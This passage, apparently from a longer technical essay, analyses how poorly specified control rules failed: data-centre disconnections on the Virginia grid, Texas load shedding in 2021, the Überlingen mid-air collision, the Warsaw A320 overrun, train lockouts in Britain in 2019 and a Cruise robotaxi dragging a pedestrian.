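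They also rebuilt two older detectors, IoTC² and VISCR, from published descriptions. Both compare the rules' commands but don't model the home's physical links. IoTC² found 38 of the 88 rules, the same as the number of logical conflicts, and VISCR found 33. Formal checkers can prove that a rule set contains no direct contradictions, but the other 50 conflicts in this test involved no contradictory commands. Both detectors also flagged harmless pairs, such as two rules that turn a plant lamp on below 200 lux and off above 800. The gap between those thresholds serves the same purpose as the gap between a pump's start and stop levels.

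SHACR takes the links in its graph from device documentation and the text of the rules, so it could easily miss a camera that somebody later moved to a different plug. It did worst on semantic conflicts, finding only 16 of 31 before the researchers added examples, and most of those it missed were in apartments with long chains of effects. None of its three conflict classes covers timing, which was what mattered when two protection rules interacted on the power grid in 2024.

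### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion Energy. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

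One of the two rules controlled the breakers on a 230 kV power line. When a fault such as a short circuit occurs, breakers at both ends of a line open to isolate it. An automatic control then closes them again, because many faults are brief and the line can often return to service immediately. If the fault is still there, the breakers reopen. This control tried three times, closing the two ends at different times in the later attempts, and then left the line out of service.

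The other rule belonged to the data centres. A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply, usually a set of batteries, that takes over when the grid voltage drops and returns the load to the grid when the voltage recovers. Some centres also count the drops. After a certain number of drops within a set time, typically three within one minute, they switch to backup power and stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. A rule that holds its state until it is reset is called a *latch*.

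At about 7 pm, a lightning arrester, which protects a line from surges, failed and caused a permanent fault. Each time the breakers closed, they reconnected the grid to the fault, and nearby voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal until they opened again.

| Dip | Time | Seconds after the first | Cause | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:00:23.351 | 0 | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 2 | 19:00:23.883 | 0.5 | First attempt, both ends | 66 ms |
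| 3 | 19:00:39.211 | 15.9 | Second attempt, end A | 58 ms |
| 4 | 19:00:44.630 | 21.3 | Second attempt, end B | 50 ms |
| 5 | 19:01:39.600 | 76.2 | Third attempt, end A | 66 ms |
| 6 | 19:01:45.016 | 81.7 | Third attempt, end B | 59 ms |

The six dips together lasted about a third of a second. The third came 16 seconds after the first, within the minute, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid and didn't return for hours.

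Whether the centres stayed connected depended on the exact numbers in the counting rule. If they had counted to four dips, they would have left only five seconds later. If they had counted to five, they would have stayed, because no one-minute period contained more than four dips. Counting to three within 15 seconds instead of 60 would also have kept them connected, as would a wait by the utility of more than a minute after the first dip before its second attempt at either end. These changes would have been easy to write down, but whoever made them would have needed to know both rules.

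Each rule would have done little harm alone. If the line had reclosed only once, the count would have stopped at two. Without the counting rule, most centres with batteries would have returned to the grid after each dip. Centres that use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries usually need someone to switch the load back by hand after even one dip. NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the reclosing sequence and the counting rule interacted.

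The grid coped well. When consumers suddenly disconnect, power stations briefly produce too much, so frequency and voltage rise. The frequency reached 60.047 Hz instead of 60 and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107 percent of its nominal value, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitors that had been supporting it. NERC warned that the risk would grow quickly with the size of the data centres.

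### The disconnection of 22 July 2026

A loss of similar size followed on 17 February 2025. The largest so far came on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and several other states. At 7:56 am a mechanical failure disconnected a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and the protection on the line cleared the fault correctly. Data centres moved 2,970 MW to backup power. The loss of that load raised the voltage, which caused a second group of centres, using 1,099 MW, to disconnect.

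Total load on PJM's system fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a net loss of about 3,800 MW. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, and PJM's account doesn't explain the difference. Operators reduced generation and lowered the voltage, and the balance between supply and demand returned to its permitted range within nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes that reliability standards allow.

The second wave is an example of coupling through the physical surroundings, like the chain of disconnections in the Iberian blackout. Only the grid connected the first group of centres to the second.

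This coupling can form a loop, because each group of centres that disconnects may raise the voltage enough to make another disconnect. In Virginia the second wave was 37 percent the size of the first, and PJM reports no third. The booksellers' loop grew instead, because their multiplier of 1.268 made each round larger than the last. The 37 percent figure comes from one morning, and the ratio depends on how many centres have similar settings, how close the voltage already is to their limits and how quickly operators respond. A larger first wave, or a grid already running at high voltage, could produce a larger second one.

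The cause of the first wave is less clear. PJM and Dominion have published only preliminary findings, which don't mention a counting rule. The centres may have responded to a single dip.

### Why each side chose its settings

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a personal commentary in POWER, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, explains why the centres switch to batteries so readily. Switching costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers can be very expensive, so owners set their equipment to switch early. NERC adds that the cooling equipment, which is essential to the centre, is also sensitive to voltage. The batteries are meant to last only until the voltage recovers or the generators start. That probably explains the counting rule, since several dips in a row can mean the supply is about to fail.

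These settings date from a time when data centres were too small to noticeably affect the grid. As the industry grew, companies copied the same designs from site to site. One data centre switching to backup power is harmless to the grid, but hundreds with similar settings respond to the same dip at almost the same moment. At each site, the switch looks like a success because the computers keep running and no alarm signals a problem.

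Grid operators regard line faults as routine, since they happen all the time and protection equipment isolates them within a fraction of a second. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said of the July fault that the centres "should not disconnect from the grid" and were too sensitive to voltage. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics were once set to disconnect them during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

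Savalia agrees with much of this. He argues that the fault lay in two protection schemes that nobody had coordinated, not in any individual setting. He wants data centres to match their settings to the utilities' reclosing sequences and to abandon counting rules that keep a site off the grid for hours. In return, he asks utilities to publish those sequences. Savalia's employer has an interest in the industry writing its own settings before regulators do. Still, his proposals would put most of the work and cost on data centres, which makes his criticism of their settings more convincing.

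Keeping a data centre connected could have considerable drawbacks. It lets the disturbance reach further into the building. Owners would have to share their settings with grid planners and test the response with their computers running, and Savalia admits that some existing sites don't have equipment that can ride through a dip at all. NERC recommended that utilities consider the possible loss of load when they configure reclosing. Reclosing settings would probably be easier to change, but fewer or slower attempts could leave a healthy line out of service for longer after a brief fault.

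### The rules that followed

*Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) compared requirements across the United States and found large gaps. Some utilities published no voltage limits within which a large load had to stay connected. Dominion required data centres to stay connected through several reclosing attempts but set no time for them to reconnect if they did leave. The problem also affected cryptocurrency mines, with 25 losses of 100 to 400 MW each in Texas and the eastern grid between late 2023 and early 2025.

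In May 2026 NERC issued an alert asking for essential actions on data centres and similar loads, with responses due in August. On 18 June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered PJM to show whether its rules for large loads were adequate. FERC (2026) suggested classing new customers as large if their peak load at one site is 50 MW or more. On 16 July, six days before the largest disconnection, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of the year.

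By then, Texas had its own limits, which the state's utility commission approved on 9 July and which took effect on 1 August. PJM proposed similar limits on 8 September. In its announcement, PJM (2026) quoted its operations director, David Souder, calling the repeated disconnections "unsustainable".

*PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a set of slides, describes PJM's proposal for data centres. A data centre may reduce its consumption during a deep voltage dip, but it must be back above 90 percent of its earlier consumption within two seconds after the voltage returns to between 90 and 110 percent of normal. A latch that needs a manual reset can't meet that deadline. The Texas rule also allows two seconds, but the clock starts as soon as the voltage is above 90 percent, with no upper limit. The difference matters when thousands of megawatts of demand disconnect at once,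 which might push the voltage above 110 percent. PJM's two seconds wouldn't begin until the voltage had come back down.

Both requirements describe the response to a single disturbance. Two utilities in PJM's area also specify how many successive disturbances a site must ride through, which addresses the counting rule more directly. Dominion requires sites to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. The attempts in July 2024 caused five dips, all within that range, so a centre that met this requirement should have stayed connected. American Electric Power requires sites to ride through only two consecutive voltage excursions, so a centre that met only this minimum could still disconnect after the third.

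If thousands of megawatts return to the grid at once, they upset the same balance that their departure did. NERC recommends agreeing in advance on how fast they return, and PJM plans to develop such rates in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, there is a rule to bring every centre back quickly but none to spread out the return of centres that have switched to backup for longer.

NERC's standards passed their final ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more, and that they still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. PJM's staff say this first phase doesn't set minimum voltage or frequency limits for riding through a disturbance, and the staff expect those limits in 2027. Patel (2026) reported on 2 December,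 in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, that NERC and PJM had each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM filed its ride-through provisions on 16 November and cited the events of 22 July as the kind of incident they should prevent, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

The new limits are easiest to apply to sites that haven't been built. Texas exempts data centres that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed agreements before then. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) would apply the requirements to an existing site if a modification on or after 1 November 2026 brought its load to 50 MW or more. A separate transitional category covers sites that had begun a connection study or signed an agreement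 before that date. PJM says it will work with existing centres on a plan to change their settings. The centres that disconnected in 2024 and 2026 were all existing sites, so the risk of another such event in the next few years depends largely on that plan.

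## Missing rankings of what must be served or obeyed first

A controller that serves several loads needs an operational priority that sets which to serve first when it can't serve them all. The power cuts in Texas in February 2021 show what happens without one. A controller or operator that takes instructions from several sources also needs a priority that sets which to obey first, and this was missing in a mid-air collision in 2002.

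### The night of 15 February 2021

In February 2021, extreme cold in Texas froze equipment at power stations and reduced the supply of natural gas, which many of them burn. For more than two days, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of its record winter demand. ERCOT could import only slightly more than 1,000 MW, so it ordered *load shedding*, the deliberate disconnection of customers.

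Load shedding protects the grid from collapse. When demand exceeds supply, the frequency falls below 60 Hz, and if it stays too low, relays disconnect power stations to protect their machines. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives a minute-by-minute account. ERCOT ordered the first load cut, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20 am on 15 February. Power stations kept failing, and at 1:51 am the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole ERCOT grid. Operators ordered several larger cuts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

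Other relays disconnect customers automatically, but they contributed only about 276 MW. Their first step was set at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency fell no lower than 59.304 Hz. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the nine-minute countdown at the power stations was running, but only people could order the cuts that would stop it. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, a preliminary version of the findings, recommended coordinating the two groups of settings.

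The cuts reached 10,500 MW by 2 am and 20,000 MW by 7 pm, and ERCOT did not order the last of the load restored until late on 17 February. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died during the cold spell, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

### How the cuts reached the gas supply

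ERCOT decides how much load to cut, and local utilities choose the circuits. Their plans spared circuits serving critical loads, which under Texas rules included hospitals, police and fire stations, important water plants and people who depended on life-sustaining equipment at home. A gas company could ask its utility for critical status, but if it didn't, the utility and ERCOT might not have known that a circuit powered gas equipment a power station needed.

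Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed had neither critical status nor any other protection from the cuts. One possible reason is that an application form excluded "field services", a category that typically includes gas producers. At least one producer had enrolled facilities in a programme for customers willing to be disconnected when ERCOT runs short of reserves.

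These arrangements created a loop:

1. Power stations fail in the cold, and ERCOT orders a cut.
2. Utilities disconnect circuits without critical loads, including some that supply gas wells and processing plants.
3. Wells and plants without backup power stop, so less gas enters the pipelines.
4. Some gas-fired power stations run short of fuel and reduce their output or stop.
5. The grid is short of power again, and ERCOT has to cut more load or restore it later.

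The loop takes time because pipelines and storage sites hold some gas in reserve. Its strength depends on how much generation each cut eventually removes. Suppose that every megawatt of cuts costs the grid g megawatts of generation through lost gas. An initial shortage of D megawatts then requires a total cut of

D + gD + g²D + … = D / (1 − g)

as long as g is less than 1. If g were 0.1, a shortage of 18,000 MW would require a cut of 20,000 MW. If g were 1 or more, cutting load could never close the gap.

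The investigators call the share of the gas facilities' power losses due to load shedding "unknown", because ice and wind were bringing down power lines while the utilities were disconnecting circuits, and many gas facilities were not on any list of critical loads. Power losses of every kind caused 23.5 percent of the decline in gas production over the whole event (21.5 percent by another figure in the same report), so load shedding was directly responsible for less than a quarter of the decline. Freezing and other weather problems caused 58 percent.

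The timing also suggests that the loop was not the main cause. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60 percent had them by the end of 14 February, before ERCOT ordered any cuts. At gas processing plants, power losses accounted for 15 percent of the decline on 14 February and 21 percent on 17 February. The cuts and further storm damage may each explain some of that increase. The loop made an existing shortage worse by an unknown amount.

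Even a small effect shows that the plans were incomplete, because utilities cut load to keep the grid running and some of those cuts reduced the grid's fuel supply. Utilities could have done better, as some did in the Southwest Power Pool, the neighbouring grid to the north, where they had already exempted circuits that supplied gas facilities. Two utilities there contacted gas companies during the emergency and either left them connected or checked that they had their own generators.

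### What changed, and the winters since

Investigators had already identified the danger after a cold spell in February 2011, naming load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production, along with frozen wells and icy roads. They recommended that utilities review which gas facilities were critical, but ten years later most of the facilities in the survey still had no protection.

In March 2021 the Texas gas regulator revised the application form to cover production and processing. Senate Bill 3, which became law in June, created a committee to map the state's electricity supply chain, including its fuel. It also told the electricity and gas regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. Only facilities prepared to operate in a weather emergency can qualify, which makes sense because supplying power to a frozen well does little good. FERC and NERC recommended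 that national standards protect critical gas facilities from both manual and automatic power cuts and bar them from programmes that reward customers for disconnecting.

The next severe winter storms led to smaller power cuts or none. In December 2022, operators in the eastern United States cut 5,400 MW of load when 90,500 MW of generation was unavailable, according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025). In January 2025, as much as 71,022 MW was unavailable across most of the eastern and Texas grids, but operators didn't have to cut any load. The investigators credit better preparation, better communication between the gas and electricity industries, and the decision to have more generating units ready. Gas production fell only slightly.

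This is good evidence that the gas and electricity systems now cope better with cold, but poor evidence about the critical-load lists. There was no load shedding in January 2025, so the lists' ability to keep gas facilities connected was not tested. The weather in Texas was also milder than in 2021. The state's longest freeze that month, during the storms of 19 to 24 January, kept average daily temperatures at or below freezing for 1.7 days in a row, compared with 6.4 days in 2021.

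### Why a longer list is not enough

Utilities can protect more critical loads by listing them, but each addition leaves fewer circuits to cut. They try to rotate outages among groups of customers, and with fewer circuits in the rotation, each group has to stay off for longer.

Automatic relays also depend on some of the same circuits. They are the last defence if the frequency falls too fast for people to react. Relays can only disconnect circuits that are still on, so utilities normally leave circuits with relays out of manual cuts. ERCOT required relays on at least 25 percent of load, divided into three steps at successively lower frequencies.

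Suppose a utility has 1,000 MW of load, with 250 MW on relay circuits and 200 MW on critical circuits. That leaves 550 MW to rotate, of which 150 MW serves gas facilities. ERCOT orders the utility to cut 275 MW, which is roughly the same share of load that Texas cut at the worst point. Half of the 550 MW must be off at any time, so each customer in the rotation loses power for 12 hours a day. If the utility lists the gas facilities as critical, only 400 MW remains in the rotation, and each customer in it loses power for 16.5 hours a day.

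The remaining customers gain from this only if the protected gas facilities keep enough generation running. If the extra fuel reduces the required cut from 275 to 200 MW, half of the 400 MW is off at any time and the customers are back to 12 hours. Protecting 150 MW of load must therefore save at least 75 MW of generation. In general, the break-even saving is

protected load × (ordered cut / original rotation pool)

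so the test becomes harder to pass as the cuts get deeper. A processing plant that supplies several power stations should pass easily, while a nearly exhausted well with large electric pumps might not. Hospitals save no generation at all, but they belong on the list for another reason.

The utility can also add some of its relay circuits to the rotation. After a cut of 275 MW, 725 MW is still connected, and 25 percent of that is about 181 MW. The relay circuits carry 250 MW, so about 69 MW is spare. The table gives the hours per day without power for customers on the ordinary circuits.

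| Ordered cut | Gas facilities unlisted | Gas facilities listed | Listed, with spare relay circuits in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 275 MW | 12 | 16.5 | 12.4 |
| 400 MW | 17.5 | 24 | 18 |

With a 400 MW cut and the longer list, no circuits are left to rotate, so every ordinary customer has no power all day. Using the spare relay circuits restores some rotation, but customers on those circuits also lose power.

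In 2021, several utilities found that they had more load on relay circuits than required, as much as 60 percent of their remaining load, according to NERC's *Managing Underfrequency Load Shed Obligations and Service to Critical Loads*. If the relays operate when that share is so large, they may disconnect too much load and push the frequency too high. ERCOT now lets utilities cut relay circuits as long as enough remain to meet the requirement. To do this safely, a utility has to measure the load on those circuits as conditions change.

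NERC also advises utilities not to give all critical loads the same priority. Some can safely go without power for several hours, so they need protection only when the cuts are likely to be long or deep. If conditions keep getting worse, utilities may have to disconnect some critical loads to save the grid. If a list only separates critical loads from the rest, an operator can't use it to decide which critical loads to disconnect first.

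### Two orders over Überlingen

Instructions also need a ranking. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev TU154M on a charter flight and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

Both aircraft had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether they are getting dangerously close. It first warns the pilots about the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. TCAS is therefore much like a rule-based controller, except that pilots carry out its commands.

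The following timeline draws on the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and on an account of it by the aviation journalist David Learmount.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet; crew obeys within 7 seconds | Flies level |
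| 36 | TCAS advises a climb; crew continues to descend | TCAS advises a descent |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order; crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

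The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The cockpit recording includes one remark that the system was commanding a climb and another that the controller was guiding them down. Two smart-home rules can send opposite commands to one oven in the same way, but the crew had only seconds to choose between theirs.

The BFU lists among the immediate causes of the collision that the crew kept descending against the advisory and that the controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation. The investigators also criticised the Swiss air navigation company, whose managers had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. Better staffing might have prevented the emergency.

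The remaining systemic cause concerned the rules on TCAS. The BFU found that the instructions from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in the ICAO rules had led regulators and manufacturers to interpret them differently. The pilot's guide to TCAS, for example, described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control. According to MiGFlug's article *Überlingen*, the BFU noted that pilots could reasonably infer from this that the controller had priority.

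Ranking the controller above TCAS in every manual would not have prevented this collision. The controller had given the Boeing no altitude instruction to resolve the conflict, so its crew would still have followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew would have obeyed the controller and descended too, as they did. If both crews had put TCAS first, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended, and the BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided.

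The planes might also have avoided colliding that night if both crews had ignored TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev had descended as it did, they would have been about 1,100 feet apart when their paths crossed. But a policy of ignoring TCAS would remove the protection it offers when a controller notices a conflict too late or not at all. The controller also had little chance to take the Boeing's advisory into account, since its crew reported the descent only 13 seconds before the collision.

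In November 2003, ICAO amended its rules so that a resolution advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction, MiGFlug reports. The BFU had asked for the ambiguity to be resolved this way. Japan had too, in its report on a 2001 near-collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft, but that report came out eleven days after the Überlingen collision. The change had to be international because an airline with a clear manual would still be at risk from an aircraft whose crew followed a different ranking.

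Each part of these two systems had a sensible rule. Utilities spared hospitals and cut other circuits to save the grid, and gas companies could apply for protection. The controller ordered one aircraft to descend, and TCAS gave the two aircraft opposite instructions. But no document ranked these loads or instructions for everyone who had to act on them. In Texas, utilities could cut any load that nobody had listed, so by default many gas facilities ranked no higher than shops and offices. The Tupolev's crew had no clear default, and they had 36 seconds before the collision when the two orders first conflicted.

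## Missing conditions on when a rule applies, stops and resets

The Tupolev's crew had two orders and no clear ranking between them, but a controller with only one rule can also do harm if the rule takes effect too late, stays in effect after the reason for it has gone, or relies on a wrong assumption about the situation. Even a rule for a single pump has to specify the levels at which the pump starts and stops, and what the pump should do if the gauge fails.

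An *entry condition* is what must be true before a rule may act, and a *reset condition* is what ends the rule's effect. An *uncertainty condition* determines what the controller does when it can't tell which situation it is in. Designers usually write these conditions with ordinary operation in mind, but an airliner in Warsaw, a fleet of commuter trains around London and a driverless car in San Francisco each encountered less ordinary situations.

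### The locked brakes at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. A passenger and one of the two pilots died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

Besides its wheel brakes, the A320 has ground spoilers and thrust reversers to slow it down after landing. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in flight, so the software kept both locked until it had evidence of a landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

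- Spoilers extend if both main landing-gear legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- Reversers deploy only if both legs are compressed.

The crew could not override either condition. The wheel brakes had a separate one, which also depended on how fast the wheels were turning.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the crew flew the approach faster than usual. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's 10-knot limit, and the crew banked slightly right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg compressed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. By then the pilots had tried the brakes and set the reversers to full. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after the left leg compressed, and the reversers reached full power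 three seconds after that, but the aircraft still left the runway at 72 knots.

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) worked out why the left leg took so long to compress. The aircraft weighed about 59 tonnes. At 152 knots, roughly its airspeed at first contact, the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes and the wheels only 7.3, less than the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both legs. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have needed about four seconds to slow down enough for the wheels to carry that load.

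The rule was circular at that speed. Spoilers destroy lift so that weight rests on the wheels, but the software would not release them until enough weight rested there. At the normal reference speed of 130 knots, the wheels would have carried 21.1 tonnes, which was enough. With so little weight on them, the worn tyres slid over about 3 mm of standing water, and the wheels never turned fast enough to meet the alternative condition on wheel speed. The two conditions were not independent ways to detect a landing, because high speed on a flooded runway blocked both.

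A different entry condition might have been enough. Two larger Airbus models, the A330 and A340, need only one main leg and the nose wheel on the ground. Leyman calculates that immediate braking under that condition, with nothing else changed, would have stopped the aircraft 2,745 metres from the start of the runway instead of 3,160. That is only 55 metres before the end, so a small error in his model could reverse the result. (He also gives a more comfortable figure of 2,510 metres, but it assumes that the tyres were gripping the runway.)

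### How much evidence of a landing is enough

The table uses the second-by-second record in the Polish report to show when the aircraft first met each of four possible conditions for releasing the spoilers, and how much runway was left at each point.

| Condition | First met | Runway left |
|---|---|---|
| One main leg compressed | 15:33:48 | 2,030 m |
| One main leg compressed, nose wheel down | 15:33:51 | 1,770 m |
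| Crew selects full reverse thrust | 15:33:52 | 1,690 m |
| Both main legs compressed (the actual rule) | 15:33:57 | 1,275 m |

Letting the spoilers rise at the first touch can be dangerous. An aircraft can bounce after its first contact, as the right leg did at Warsaw, and with the spoilers up it may lose its lift while it is back in the air and drop onto the runway. The crew may also need to abandon the landing and climb away. The Main Commission concluded that this was justified at Warsaw and still feasible, and it criticised the crew for braking instead. A looser condition would have helped the crew to stop, but spoilers that had already destroyed the lift would have made climbing away harder and more dangerous.

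The investigators recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would probably have worked at Warsaw, since the aircraft was on the ground when the pilots asked for reverse thrust. But the investigators also found that the bounce had misled the pilots into thinking both main landing gear legs were on the runway. A crew that made the same mistake a few feet above the runway could use the override and lose the lift holding the aircraft up.

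Leyman heard informally that Airbus later chose a compromise, in which the logic removes part of the lift immediately on touchdown but leaves enough for the aircraft to climb away. The controller takes a mild, reversible step on weak evidence of a landing and waits for stronger evidence before taking the full one. The partial step slows the aircraft less than full spoilers would, but it puts more weight on the wheels, which helps the aircraft meet the remaining condition.

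The investigators concluded that the crew's decisions caused the accident and that the locked brakes affected those decisions. The aircraft's speed partly supports that judgment, because at a height of 50 feet it was flying 29 knots above its reference speed, and Lufthansa's manual allowed at most 20 extra knots. But according to Leyman, the braking logic worked only up to 23 extra knots. A crew who followed the manual exactly would have had 3 knots to spare for gusts, in weather that might bring winds of 30 knots. Airbus's manual set the limit at 15 extra knots, which left a margin of 8.

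### A condition that generators met too easily

An entry condition can also be too loose. At 4:52 pm on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line north of London. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, a large wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station stopped supplying the grid within about a second. Some small local generators also disconnected, and the grid's frequency began to fall from its normal 50 Hz.

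Many small generators had a rule to disconnect if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. A rapid change can mean that a generator has lost its connection to the main grid and is feeding an isolated stretch of local lines, which is dangerous. That afternoon the generators were still connected, and the frequency was falling across the country. The rule disconnected an estimated 350 to 430 MW of generation unnecessarily, which made the shortage worse.

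Total losses reached about 1,500 MW, while the grid operator, ESO, held reserves for a loss of 1,000 MW. Without the unnecessary disconnections, the loss would still have exceeded the reserves, though by much less. The industry was already raising the limit from 0.125 to 1 Hz per second, according to ESO's *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). A higher limit should cause fewer false alarms, but it may also delay detection of a generator that really is isolated.

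When the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, automatic relays disconnected 1.15 million customers to protect the grid. All of them had power again within 45 minutes. The railway took much longer to recover, although most of it never lost power.

### Trains that could not restart

The trains involved were Class 700 and Class 717 models, which Siemens builds and Govia Thameslink Railway runs on lines into London. The rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, published its investigation as *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020). The frequency of the railway's power supply stayed below 49.0 Hz for about 33 seconds, and 29 trains disconnected their motors within a fifth of a second of it falling below that level.

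Drivers restarted seven of these trains by resetting the battery. The other 22 stayed locked until a technician arrived with a laptop. Two more trains were stuck behind them, and staff had to evacuate passengers from 30 trains in all. The railway cancelled 371 services completely and 220 in part, and full service returned within 24 hours. (Other accounts give a higher count. RAIL's *Software prevented GTR Desiro City's from being reset* reports that 60 trains shut down.)

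The rule was to disconnect the motors if the supply frequency fell below 49.0 Hz, apparently to prevent the equipment that feeds them from interfering with signalling circuits, which it could do at the wrong frequency. The threshold matches a note in the European standard for railway power. The standard allows the supply to fall as low as 47.0 Hz, but according to the note, trains are expected to run normally only between 49 and 51 Hz. The note provides for disconnecting their motors outside that range.

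The risk of interference ends when the frequency recovers, so the rule should stop applying then too. Siemens told the regulator that its original design stopped the motors below 49 Hz and restarted them automatically above 49.5 Hz, a gap like the one in the pump rules. But neither of the two software versions in service that day restarted the trains automatically. Trains with the older version needed a driver to restart them, while those with the newer version needed a technician. The regulator's report doesn't explain how the automatic restart was lost.

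Siemens made the newer version stricter because a battery reset could clear serious faults as well as harmless ones. Many harmless faults locked a train, and drivers used the reset to clear them. But a driver could also clear a serious fault without knowing what it was and restore power to damaged equipment, which could lead to fire or electrocution. Siemens therefore drew up a list of conditions that only a technician could clear, including low supply frequency.

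This was a sensible remedy for a reset that was too easy, but it stranded 22 trains on 9 August. A few technicians can cover a whole fleet when damaged components affect one train at a time, but a drop in frequency affects every train on the network at once. The operator immediately sent out 18 technicians for the 22 locked trains, some of which were hard to reach.

ESO wrote that the protection on some trains had not operated "as expected". The Office of Rail and Road found that it had operated as designed, though nobody had explicitly intended the whole fleet to respond this way. Both descriptions are consistent with a specification failure. Siemens accepted that a brief fall in frequency should never have required a permanent lock.

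The trains had no rule for restarting when the frequency was back above 49.5 Hz. With one, passengers would have had only a short unexplained stop, because the frequency returned to normal within five minutes. Ofgem concluded that an automatic reset would have avoided the disruption to these trains, and the rail regulator thought a reset was unlikely to increase the safety risk.

A lower threshold would also have kept the trains running that day. The operator said the trains should have worked down to 48.5 Hz, according to slides by Bialek (2019), and the frequency never fell that far. But if a later disturbance took the frequency down to 48.4 Hz, the trains would lock again and still need technicians. An automatic reset would restart them after a dip of any depth, once the frequency recovered.

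Automatic resets also carry risks when the cause has not gone away. The power line that lightning struck on 9 August returned to service by itself after 20 seconds, but in Virginia in 2024 the same kind of control helped to trigger the latch in the data centres' protection. Designers of a reset condition therefore need to ask whether the controller can detect that the danger has passed. A train can measure the supply frequency, but it may be unable to detect whether a damaged component is safe to switch on, so it is reasonable to require a technician in that case.

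Siemens agreed to change the software so that low frequency no longer causes a permanent lock. The regulator also told the company to check every other condition on the list.

### A robotaxi that moved too soon

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

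The taxi's response to a collision resembled a set of if-then rules. The car as a whole was not a rule-based controller, because parts of its software had learned from data. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a subsystem that detected collisions and selected a response based on the point of impact, the apparent severity and the other road users involved. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was.

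Pulling over keeps a stopped car from blocking a traffic lane and possibly causing another crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, suggests that public criticism may also have influenced the design, because earlier robotaxis had attracted a lot of publicity by getting stuck in traffic. His analysis draws on two reports that Cruise commissioned, one of them heavily redacted.

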